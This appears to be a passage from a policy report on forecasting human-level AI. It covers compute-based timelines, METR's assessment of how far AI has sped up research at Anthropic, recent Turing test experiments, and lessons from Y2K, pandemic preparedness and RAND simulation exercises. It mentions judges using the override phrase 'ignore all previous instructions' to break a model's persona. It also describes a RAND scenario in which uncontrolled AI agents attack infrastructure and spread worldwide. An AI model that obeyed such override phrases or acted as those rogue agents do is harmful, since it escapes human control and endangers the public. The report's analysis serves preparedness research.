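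Cotra's median forecast in 2020 was about 2050. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she moved it to about 2040, partly because she thought AI that could automate research would be sufficient and easier to build.

The main objection, which Yudkowsky made in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), is that machines need not use computation the way brains or evolution do. Cotra's method is more elaborate than Moravec's, but both assume that we can estimate from the brain how much computing power is enough. Assigning probabilities to several anchors reduces the risk of relying on a wrong one, but doesn't help if none of them is relevant.

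The assumption about algorithms is also outdated. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the computation needed to reach a given performance had been halving about every eight months. Using that estimate in the simplified version raises the rate from 1.3 doublings a year to 2.4. A goal that was 30 years away becomes 16 years away, with no change to any estimate of the brain. AI that speeds up research on algorithms could shorten this further, and later forecasting models give that effect more weight.

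### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project's model forecasts AI progress in three stages. AI first takes over the coding at an AI company, then learns to choose promising experiments (a skill the modellers call research taste), and finally does all the research. The model tracks effective compute, or computing power adjusted for better algorithms. As AI takes over more of the work, research speeds up and effective compute grows faster.

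The AI Futures Project's forecast dates have moved both later and earlier. When *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for the start of very rapid AI-driven progress was 2028, a year later than in the scenario, according to Astral Codex Ten. In December 2025, the project replaced the scenario's calculations with its *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put full automation of coding three to five years later than before, largely because the modellers now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates earlier, and in August they moved them slightly earlier again.

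Until August, the model used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute automated coding would need. The modellers then added two other methods, based on company revenue and on how much AI speeds up software engineers. In November, METR's findings at Anthropic led them to try several ways of dating the first AI that could replace all of a company's human researchers. These are some of the results in Lifland and colleagues:

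| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's ratings of how much work AI does | Late 2027 |
| Run the full model, keeping only cases that match METR's estimate for November 2026 | February 2027 |

The methods mostly agree, but they share data. The full model's result uses METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed, and the third row uses Anthropic's own ratings, so a mistake about Anthropic would affect more than one date.

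The most serious objection to the model is that it depends on choices the data can't settle, such as whether each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less. A work-year horizon then arrives after about 22 months instead of 30, and the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months (4/0.1). A few years of noisy measurements can hardly distinguish this from steady doubling. Lifland and his co-authors acknowledge that people strongly disagree about this choice and that it can vastly change the predictions.

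The modellers also failed to foresee the development that changed their forecast dates in November. They calculate from METR's report that AI had sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. To produce the new forecast, they kept only the simulations in which it happened. This is the right way to update the forecast if the model describes AI research correctly. But the surprise may mean that the model is wrong, in which case the simulations they kept matched events by luck and may predict later progress poorly. Lifland and his co-authors looked for the cause of the surprise but reached no strong conclusion.

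### How much AI research AI already does

AI companies have begun to publish their own figures. Anthropic says that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", under human supervision, rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. These figures come from ratings by Anthropic's own models. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set the priorities, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour agent tasks needed human intervention.

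Neither figure shows how much faster research has become. AI could lead a quarter of the work and save little time if that quarter was easy or if people were waiting for something else. A reader's comment on a post by Kwa gives the example of engineers who spend half their time coding and half on other work, where every piece of code needs a fixed amount of that other work. Even if coding took no time, they could at most double their output.

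Employees' estimates are much higher. In informal polls and interviews, those using Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR that they were on average about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, with Claude Mythos 5, the figure was about half that. If the whole company is improving its models only twice as fast, either these estimates are much too high or something other than staff time, perhaps computing power for experiments, now limits research. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) called a staff survey weak evidence because of its small sample and its wording, and because people tend to answer such questions inaccurately.

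METR's estimate of about twice the former pace comes mainly from test scores on well-defined tasks. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the former pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other laboratories' models. METR tentatively attributes 80% of the current speed-up to AI, which fits Lifland's figure, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7.

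That 80% is harder to defend than the speed-up itself. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. But according to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it, and Anthropic may have improved quickly partly because it was catching up with its rivals. A company can spend more on staff and experiments without growing its training runs any faster, so METR's finding about training doesn't rule out spending as a cause. The cause matters because budgets eventually limit spending, while AI can help build better AI, which then helps more.

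### Who can check the figures

Mother Jones reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They saw scores for unreleased models, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 employees, but did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could say when this had happened and whether a conclusion depended on it, and was free to publish its main conclusions about risk.

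ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprinted a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that helping other companies go faster would make the risks worse. That is a reasonable argument against publishing the evidence, but not against a government sending its own experts to read it under a duty of secrecy.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR's access revealed that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which outsiders had missed. Anthropic considered a higher figure plausible but thought its estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

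The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. But Anthropic treats a doubling of its pace as a threshold, and readers of the public version could easily have concluded that the threshold was still some way off. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

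Anthropic has since said it will give six METR staff access similar to that of its employees. It offered this voluntarily, and no law stops it from ending the arrangement. If it did, a government that relies on METR's warnings could lose them.

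## The Turing test as a sign of arrival

Outsiders can't check most of the evidence METR saw at Anthropic, but anybody can run a Turing test. It takes a judge, a person, a publicly available model and a few minutes of typing, and people need no training to understand the result. For decades, people expected that a machine would pass only when human-level AI had arrived or was close. In 2025 machines passed a carefully controlled version, but people still disagreed about when AGI would arrive.

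### The imitation game and Turing's two forecasts

Alan Turing described the test in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) as a game for three people. A judge sits apart from a man and a woman and asks them both typed questions. The man tries to make the judge mistake him for the woman, while the woman tries to help the judge. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the judge would be wrong as often as before. He proposed this question to replace "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss.

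Turing's standard compares the machine with a man pretending to be a woman, so it sets no fixed percentage for passing. If men fool the judge in 40% of games, a machine that also does so in 40% meets the standard. In the version researchers now treat as standard, a machine and a person both claim to be the human, so a machine that judges can't tell from a person should win half its games.

In a separate, better-known forecast in the same paper, Turing said he believed that in about fifty years, a computer with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits would play the imitation game so well that an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. That capacity is 125 megabytes, about 6,000 times that of the Manchester computer he described. Home computers had roughly that much memory by 2000, but nobody had written a program that could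 pass the test. Hans Moravec's forecasts had the same weakness, because they were based on computing power and could not show when someone would write the software.

Turing also expected that by the end of the twentieth century people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". In 2026, people still disagree about whether machines think.

Two years later, Turing gave a much longer estimate in a BBC radio discussion, *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (1952). He told the mathematician Max Newman that it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with "no questions barred", as Newman put it. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot therefore calls it a myth that he expected a machine to pass around 2000.

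The two estimates are compatible. A judge who is right 70% of the time still usually spots the machine, so Turing expected partial success by about 2000 and full success no earlier than 2052. On the radio, he let the judge ask anything and let the machine use "all sorts of tricks", such as pretending to be a foreigner. A program later won a contest by posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. Journalists reported that it had passed the Turing test, but Proudfoot says it had not.

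### The test inside definitions of AGI

Ray Kurzweil has bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. In late October 2025, 525 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) gave an 85% chance that AI would pass the bet's version of the test in time.

At about the same time, 175 forecasters on the Metaculus question *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) gave a median date of 10 May 2029, which implies only a little over a 50% chance that an AI will pass by the end of that year. In an adversarial Turing test, informed judges try to expose the machine and the human participants try to prove they are human. Either forecasters think the version in the bet is much easier, or the two groups disagree about AI.

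Other forecasters made the test part of their definition of AGI. In January 2023, the group Samotsvety said AGI would arrive when somebody developed a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test against a human who could consult experts and was better than 95% of people at answering knowledge questions. On average, eight members gave a 31% chance that this would happen by 2030 and a 63% chance by 2050, though the group's track record comes mostly from questions about events less than a year away.

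Under Samotsvety's rule, a machine passes if at least half of the judges rate it as more human than at least a third of the human participants. This is more lenient than it looks. With three human participants, the machine passes even if half of the judges rank it as the least human. If judges couldn't tell it from the people, only a quarter would rank it last on average. The test's difficulty comes from the skill of the judges and the human participants.

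Forecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament estimated when a single system would be able to reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions well across many fields, solve programming problems of the kind set in job interviews, and learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge within 100 hours of play. The median date was 2060 for superforecasters and 2046 for experts, according to a summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute. The forecasters made their last changes a month before ChatGPT came out. On another question, which involved no tests, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed.

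Metaculus also set four conditions for "weakly general AI". One is passing a Turing test as hard as the one for the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot competition. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this the hardest of the four because it is the only adversarial one.

If the post is right, the Turing test is a poor warning of weakly general AI. A system that had already met the other three conditions would count as weakly general AI on the day it passed the test, which leaves no lead time. Under Samotsvety's definition, the test never gives lead time, because arrival means passing it.

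One Metaculus question does treat the two events separately. Forecasters estimate how many years after an AI passes the silver test somebody will develop AGI. In October 2025, the median answer from 41 forecasters was 1.33 years, with a range from 1.07 to 2.84 years. If the gap were 16 months, as in the median answer, a government would have four months to decide on a measure that takes one year to prepare, and a measure that takes two years would come too late even if the government decided at once. If the gap were 2.84 years, the two-year measure would be ready in time if the government decided within ten months.

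Forty-one people is a small group, and nobody can check their calibration on a question like this. But they gave the most direct estimate of how much warning the test would provide, and the period they estimated is shorter than most laws take to prepare.

### What happened when people ran the test

In March 2025, two cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego reported the first experiment in which machines passed the three-party test, in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025). They recruited 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human whom the judge had to identify. The judge exchanged text messages with a person and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then decided which one was human.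 The median round had eight messages.

The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa 3.1 with two sets of instructions each. The shorter set contained the rules, some recent news, and an instruction to convince the judge that the model was human. The longer set added the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, the researchers also tested ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules, and GPT-4o without the persona.

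The table shows how often judges chose the machine as the human, over 1,023 games.

| Machine | Students | Online participants | All judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

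With the persona, LLaMa did about as well as the people it competed with, and GPT-4.5 did better. A result near 50% could also mean the judges weren't trying. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check for this, and the judges correctly chose the human over ELIZA in 77% of games.

ELIZA's score also shows how modest Turing's forecast for 2000 was. He predicted that judges would be right no more than 70% of the time, which means a program would fool them in at least 30% of games. ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s, fooled judges in 27% of its 73 games with online participants. The three-point gap is well inside the margin of error.

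Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, added a 15-minute version of the test. Another 205 people, recruited through Prolific, played 396 games and exchanged a median of 22 messages per conversation. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the researchers used GPT-5 with the same persona. Judges chose GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%.

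The researchers conclude that the judges' lack of time was not the only reason the machines passed. That seems right, but the extra time may have helped the judges a little. Among online participants, LLaMa's score fell from 65% in the short games to 56% in the long ones, and ELIZA's fell from 27% to 17%, though with so few games either drop could be chance. GPT-5 scored lower than GPT-4.5, but this is weaker evidence about the effect of time because the model changed as well.

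### Tests with one partner, in Finnish, by voice and among friends

The largest experiment, *Human or Not*, used a simpler design in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a bot and guessed which it was, as Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) recount in *Who are you?*. They guessed correctly in 68% of all games and in 60% of games against bots, so the bots fooled them 40% of the time.

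The 40% is not comparable with GPT-4.5's 73%, because players who talk to one partner can't judge a machine and a person side by side. Someone who calls every partner a bot will be right about all the bots and wrong about all the people. In an earlier two-party study by Jones and Bergen, judges took the best version of GPT-4 for a human in 49.7% of games, short of the 66% for real people. When researchers gave judges a person and an older language model to compare, the judges identified the machine more than 90% of the time.

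*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) gave a language model a Turing test in Finnish because the researchers expected a small language and culture to be harder to imitate. The model still met the standard for a pass that they had set in advance. In 36 games, the judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times.

Thirty-six games is too few to show that judges can't tell the difference between the machine and a person. If judges were really right 60% of the time, a study of that size would fail to detect it about three times in four. Turing tests in general have this problem, because the machine passes when researchers find no difference, and a smaller study is less likely to find one. GPT-4.5's result does not have this problem because judges chose it as the human significantly more often than they chose real people.

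People can still usually recognize an AI system by its speech. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people judged whether one speaker in a recorded conversation was a speech-to-speech AI system. They were right 73% of the time overall, and 84% of the time when the conversation included a machine. Nine AI models given the same task averaged 45%, and the best reached 63%, so a government couldn't rely on AI to do the judging.

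Wellyanto and colleagues made the task harder with the Personal Imitation Game, in which the machine must imitate a particular person. A judge talks for up to ten minutes with someone the judge knows and with an impersonator. The researchers first tested human impersonators in 30 rounds among groups of three friends. The judges picked the right friend in 17 rounds (57%), which is not clearly better than chance with so few rounds. The human impersonators therefore succeeded in 43% of rounds, and a machine would only need to match that rate to meet Turing's original standard.

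The researchers had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro imitate the study's lead author, using his personality test, his 2,400-word autobiography and relevant extracts from ten years of his messages. Twenty of his friends and colleagues acted as judges. They chose the machine over a friend imitating him in seven of ten rounds, and chose the author over the machine in 13 of 20, but neither result is distinguishable from guessing.

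The rules protected the impersonators by requiring players to discuss a set problem, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper, and barring unrelated personal questions. A friend who could ask what birthday presents they had given each other would probably have done much better. Newman's condition of "no questions barred" rules out this kind of protection.

### What the judges were testing

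The judges in Jones and Bergen's experiments tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games. They made small talk in 61% and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half. Their most common reasons for a verdict were the style of the writing and how smoothly the conversation went, though some judges just had a feeling.

Definitions of human-level AI concern the ability to do work, which five minutes of small talk barely tests. Between February 2025 and March 2026, METR's time horizons for leading models, which measure the length of tasks they can complete, rose from about one hour to at least 16 hours. A Turing test would have missed this progress because judges already identified the machine as human more often than they did real people, leaving its score almost no room to rise.

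Bergen draws a similar conclusion in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. He says that AI can already answer many questions better than people can, so the test is increasingly measuring "humanlikeness". He adds that the models succeeded by making human mistakes, and that this is not the kind of intelligence Turing seems to have had in mind.

The experiments showed that a publicly available model, with suitable instructions, can replace a stranger in a short text conversation without the other person noticing. That is enough for some customer service and a good deal of fraud, so the capability that makes protection against fake people online necessary already exists. Jones warns that people should be much less confident that strangers they chat with online are human.

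### The objection that the test is too easy

People readily see a mind in simple machines, a tendency known as the ELIZA effect, and critics of the Turing test argue that this makes them poor judges. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) sets out a reading in which a pass might then reveal more about the judge's limits than about the machine.

Jones and Bergen reply by citing the judges' explanations. Many who picked ELIZA as the human did so because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI, not because they thought it was intelligent. The researchers also point out that a machine in a three-party test has to seem more human than a real person, and they doubt that simple tricks could achieve this.

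The second reply is weaker than it looks, because the judge picks whichever stranger better fits an idea of what people are like online. GPT-4.5's character, a slangy, introverted 19-year-old, may fit that idea better than a psychology student typing carefully for course credit. Jones and Bergen suggest that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if told to play the same character.

The judges chose GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of games, which raises a further doubt about the test. If they couldn't tell the two participants apart, they should have chosen each about half the time. Reversing every verdict would have made 73% of them correct, so the conversations evidently contained clues to which participant was the machine, and the judges misread them.

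*Beyond pass or fail* proposes a way to study this problem, in an experiment with 3,824 human participants. It separates what a conversation reveals from how well a judge reads it, and uses both people and AI systems as judges. The distinction matters when the test serves as a warning of human-level AI, because judges can learn. If the public works out that slang and typing errors don't prove a writer is human, a machine that passed last year could fail this year without having changed. A government that had treated the pass as a sign of AGI would then have to explain why the same machine now fails.

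### The objection that the test is too hard

Turing himself raised the opposite objection, that a machine might think very well and still be bad at imitating a person. In the same way, a man who pretended to be a machine would give himself away at once by being slow and inaccurate at arithmetic, even though he can think.

Turing called this a very strong objection but answered that it need not trouble anyone if a machine passes. A pass is good evidence of thinking, but a fail proves nothing. That is enough for the question Turing cared about, but not for a government that wants a warning, because the dangerous case is a highly capable machine that fails.

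The risk has grown since 1950, because the machine now has to hide more of what it can do. Turing gave an example of this hiding, in which the judge asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764 and, after about thirty seconds, gets the answer 105,621, which is 100 too low. In Jones and Bergen's experiments, judges were especially accurate when they took a lack of knowledge as a sign that someone was human. To pass, a system that knows more than any expert has to hide that knowledge on every subject a judge might raise.

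The evidence so far is against the usual reply that a capable enough machine would work out what to hide. GPT-4.5 was told it was in a Turing test, but it won only 36% of its games without the persona instructions, compared with 73% with them. Bergen concludes that the models can appear human but are not as good at figuring out what that requires.

A model may also fail the test for reasons unrelated to its ability. Jones and Bergen note that, without any instructions, it would admit to being an AI. Samotsvety's forecasters saw the same problem in their own definition and warned that judges might still be able to identify an AGI long after it had become extremely capable and valuable. They told members to follow the spirit of the definition instead of the letter, which is reasonable advice for forecasters but doesn't help officials who have to apply a trigger.

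### Whether the 2025 result warned anybody

Meta released LLaMa 3.1 in July 2024, eight months before Jones and Bergen published. Anyone with enough computing power could have run the test in the meantime by giving the model a persona and recruiting judges. The journal version and most of the publicity came in May 2026. Because the test gives a warning only when somebody runs it, such delays can easily take a year from the lead time, which is most of the 16 months that Metaculus forecasters expected between a silver Turing test and AGI.

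If the March 2025 result had counted as the silver test, that median would have put AGI in about July 2026, and the top of the range in early 2028. But forecasters didn't treat the result as conclusive, and seven months later Metaculus was still collecting forecasts for a longer and harder test. A reader who replied to the Effective Altruism Forum post *Large language models pass the Turing test* thought nobody should say AI had passed until it did so under further conditions.

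This Turing test result is too open to dispute to be a good trigger for public preparation. The sceptics had a fair point in demanding a harder test, though doing so after a machine has passed can look like bad faith. Turing never said who the judges should be, how much they should know or what they should gain by being right. Newspapers had also announced a pass before, for a chatbot posing as a Ukrainian boy.

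The result doesn't seem to have changed the most influential forecasts either. When Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates earlier in 2026, they relied on measurements of coding and AI research. Press coverage gave the public little reason to connect the test with AGI. In *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, Dolan (2026) wrote on the psychology site PsyPost that passing does not mean a machine has human intelligence, and discussed trust and manipulation instead.

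They were probably right not to react more strongly. How much a pass should change a forecast depends on how much more likely a pass is if AGI is near than if AGI is far away. A system trained on an enormous amount of human conversation could be good at chatting in either case.

Suppose a planner gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving within three years, and thinks a machine would pass a five-minute Turing test with 90% probability if AGI is that close and 60% probability if it isn't. After a pass, the chance of AGI within three years is (0.2 × 0.9)/(0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6), or about 27%. These probabilities are invented for illustration. A pass would raise the forecast a lot only if a machine were unlikely to pass when AGI is not close.

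### What a longer test could add

A two-hour test with expert judges would be stronger evidence because fewer systems with limited abilities could pass it. The same planner might give a machine an 80% chance of passing this test if AGI is within three years and a 10% chance if it isn't.

| Test | Chance of a pass if AGI is near | Chance of a pass if AGI is not near | Chance that AGI is near after a pass |
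|---|---|---|---|
| Five minutes, ordinary judges | 90% | 60% | 27% |
| Two hours, expert judges | 80% | 10% | 67% |

The harder test would give the planner stronger evidence but less lead time, because a machine has to be more capable to pass it and will probably do so later. Some forecasters have made the harder test part of their definition of AGI, in which case passing it may leave no lead time at all.

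A longer time limit might not by itself make the test harder. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people read two group discussions, one written by humans and one by a language model, and tried to pick out the human one. Accuracy rose until the discussions were eight posts long, then fell back to about chance at sixteen, perhaps because readers lost concentration. Over the whole range, length made no significant difference. These readers could not ask questions, and a judge who can would presumably make better use of two hours. But Jones and Bergen's judges who had 15 minutes exchanged nearly three times as many messages as those who had five, and still did no better than chance against the language models.

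Better judging may matter more than extra time. In the five-minute games, judges did best when they typed nonsense or told the other participant to ignore all previous instructions, a familiar way to make a language model drop its role. Few judges tried either, and those who did may have been better judges anyway. People who said they knew a lot about language models were no more accurate than others. Jones and Bergen suggest recruiting experts in AI or psychology, paying judges for correct answers, and letting them practise with feedback. They left these changes, and tests of an hour or more, to future experiments.

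Such a test, with a hundred two-hour games, would take only 200 hours each from the experts and the human participants, and would measure the judges' accuracy to within about ten percentage points. A government could repeat it every few months with the best available models and record how long trained judges need before they are right 80% of the time. If that time rose from ten minutes to an hour and then to two, officials could see the trend before any machine passed.

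The trend would still track imitation, so it would miss a system that excels at research but is very bad at imitating a person. A laboratory could also keep such a system to itself. If judges began to fail in a long adversarial test, that could therefore justify preparing sooner, but their continued success would not make it safe for a government to delay.

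## Evidence from past emergencies and simulation exercises

A warning of human-level AI is useful only if governments act on it in time. Two earlier warnings give some idea of how governments respond. Programmers knew the date of the Year 2000 computer problem decades ahead and knew how to fix it. Experts were sure that another pandemic would come but could not say when.

### A known date and a known repair

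Early programmers stored years as two digits to save memory, so many computers would have read 2000 as 1900. The American computer scientist Bob Bemer warned about this in print in 1971, 29 years ahead, but had little effect. Concern spread in the industry after the consultant Peter de Jager published *Doomsday 2000* in Computerworld in 1993. Britain's government set up a campaign body, Action 2000, in 1997. In February 1998, 23 months before the deadline, President Clinton created a council to coordinate American repairs.

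The US Social Security Administration began its Y2K repairs in 1989, and in the last days of 1998 Clinton announced that its systems were ready. An agency that needed the same nine years but waited for the president's Y2K council in 1998 would have finished around 2007. Most agencies started later than Social Security but still finished in time, because they could hire contractors and repair their critical systems first. Money can shorten preparation when people know how to fix the problem.

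The US federal government spent about $8.5 billion preparing its computers for the Y2K bug. The Department of Commerce put the cost to the whole country at about $100 billion, and the research firm Gartner had estimated $300–600 billion worldwide. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. The Pentagon lost data from some spy satellites for several hours. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them an incorrect estimate of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

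People still disagree about whether Y2K preparations were worth the money. In *The Y2K Scare* (2005), the economist John Quiggin pointed out that countries and small organisations that had done little also had few problems. He thought many could have waited and repaired whatever broke. The software engineer Martyn Thomas responded to this kind of criticism in a 2017 lecture, *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, arguing that programmers had found and fixed serious faults beforehand. Late starters also benefited from repairs that large software suppliers had already made.

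Both views can be partly right. Waiting for a failure before fixing a system is reasonable for a school's payroll but reckless for a bank or a power station, and nobody knows how much of the $100 billion went to each kind of system. A government that prepares well for human-level AI may face the same complaint, because if no disaster happens, people can't easily tell whether the preparation prevented one.

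### A likely event with no date

Between January and August 2019, the US Department of Health and Human Services ran an exercise called Crimson Contagion with 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and dozens of hospitals. In the scenario, tourists brought a new strain of influenza back from China, 110 million Americans fell ill and 586,000 died. According to the draft report of October 2019, which the New York Times published the following March, federal agencies were unsure which of them was in charge, states didn't know how to request supplies, and American manufacturers could not make enough protective equipment.

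Doctors confirmed the first American case of COVID-19 three months after the draft. That was too little time to build mask factories but enough to settle who was in charge. Britain had more time after its 2016 exercise, Cygnus, found that the country could not cope with a severe influenza pandemic, but officials had not finished acting on most of the lessons when COVID-19 arrived.

In October 2019, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the first Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on how well prepared they were for epidemics. The United States came first, with 83.5 out of 100, and Britain came second. Both went on to have high death rates from COVID-19. Abbey and colleagues (2020) found that the scores did not predict how well rich countries dealt with the first months of the pandemic. *Pandemic Preparedness and COVID-19*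 (2022) compared 177 countries and found no meaningful link between the scores and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Countries where people trusted the government and each other had fewer infections.

Ledesma and colleagues (2023) found more support for the index after correcting for two distortions. Rich countries have older populations, who are more likely to die of COVID-19, and countries with good laboratories record more of their deaths. After these corrections, countries with higher scores tended to have lower excess mortality, although the United States did much worse than its score implied. Some of the researchers had worked on the index, but their corrections are sensible. The index probably did measure what countries were able to do, but it could not measure whether leaders would use those abilities or whether the public would cooperate.

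Human-level AI resembles a pandemic more than it resembles the Year 2000 problem, but it is harder to prepare for than either.

| | Year 2000 problem | Pandemic | Human-level AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Known | Unknown | Unknown |
| Earlier cases to learn from | Small date errors | Several a century | None |
| Remedy | Known and testable in advance | Partly known | Mostly untested |
| Recognising the event | By the calendar | By laboratory tests | Open to dispute |
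| Who gains if it comes sooner | Nobody | Nobody | Companies that build it |

Planners can use past pandemics to estimate the chance of another, but they can't make the same calculation for human-level AI because it has no earlier cases. There were four influenza pandemics in the century before 2018, which implies about a 4% chance each year. The chance of at least one in ten years is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about one in three, which is high enough to justify permanent stockpiles and laboratories.

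The incentives differ even more. A company whose software had a date bug wanted it fixed before the deadline, so its interests roughly matched the public's. A company close to human-level AI may gain a great deal by reaching it early.

### Planning for forecasts to fail

Britain had planned mainly for an influenza pandemic when the coronavirus arrived. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, argued in *Driving in the Dark* (2011) that governments should expect this kind of mistake. He thinks people will always want more prediction than anyone can supply, because each successful forecast leads to demands for a more detailed one. For example, an adviser who learns that a country will probably build a nuclear weapon immediately wants to know when, how many it will build and how reliable they will be.

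Danzig relies heavily on the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who put more than 27,000 questions to 284 political and economic experts over 15 years and found few signs that expertise improved their forecasts. Danzig adds that it is harder to predict when something will happen than what will happen. Europeans had discussed a great war for decades before 1914, yet bond prices did not fall significantly in the weeks after the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, because investors had no idea war was so close.

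Danzig thinks it helps to write several scenarios instead of one forecast, but that any small set of scenarios is arbitrary and the real future may lie outside it. He wants the US Department of Defense to "prepare to be unprepared" by deciding faster, leaving some choices until late in a project, and buying equipment that it can adapt or soon replace. He also wants the armed services and allies to try different solutions, even if this is somewhat less efficient, because nobody knows which will be needed.

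Flexible production reduces the lead time a government needs. Danzig's example is a defence research programme that claimed it could make a million doses of vaccine against a previously unknown virus within 16 weeks. Events in 2020 partly supported his argument. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, but flexible production did not remove the slowest step, the trials, which took most of the year.

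Slow decisions can waste even a clear warning. Roadside bombs caused 50–80% of American deaths in Iraq between mid-2005 and early 2008, and all the main types had appeared by 2004 or 2005. The Pentagon took more than two years to act on a request for vehicles built to withstand them. A National Defense University study put most of the blame on resistance within the armed services, whose leaders hoped that such wars would soon be over, though one defender of the delay said that nobody could have predicted the need in 2003. In *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, a ChinaTalk interview about AI, Danzig similarly complains that the department has had enough warning and needs to act.

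Forecasts are still useful despite Danzig's argument. The Year 2000 forecast was exactly right, and his argument concerns complicated matters years or decades ahead. Someone also has to predict which abilities are worth keeping flexible. But his advice suits human-level AI well, because credible forecasters disagree by decades about when it will arrive, and a flexible measure loses less of its value if they are wrong.

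### Two hours in the Situation Room

Nobody has lived through the arrival of human-level AI, so researchers have asked officials to simulate it. RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises use a method it had earlier applied to nuclear proliferation and, as described in its *Strategic Information Warfare*, to attacks on computer networks. Ten to sixteen people usually play the senior members of the US National Security Council for two hours. They hear about a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future and discuss what to tell the president, then repeat the discussion after an unexpected development.

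RAND's Rich Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios by October 2025, totaling more than 1,400 hours of play. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts the number in the hundreds. Girven says the aim is preparedness, not prediction.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. A cyberattack on vehicles, drones and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and the government can't tell who is responsible. A week later, it learns that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and have spread around the world.

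Players' advice depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If it was China, they wanted to prepare for a wider conflict, perhaps over Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks before the AI spread further. The government could hardly do both. Players did find some measures that made sense in either case, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might control.

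Players also found that they had no good way to shut down selected machines, no detailed plan and perhaps no safe means of communication. Their wish to know the attacker's identity is unsurprising, because RAND's designers had withheld it. The clash between the two responses is more informative because it came from the players' own reasoning.

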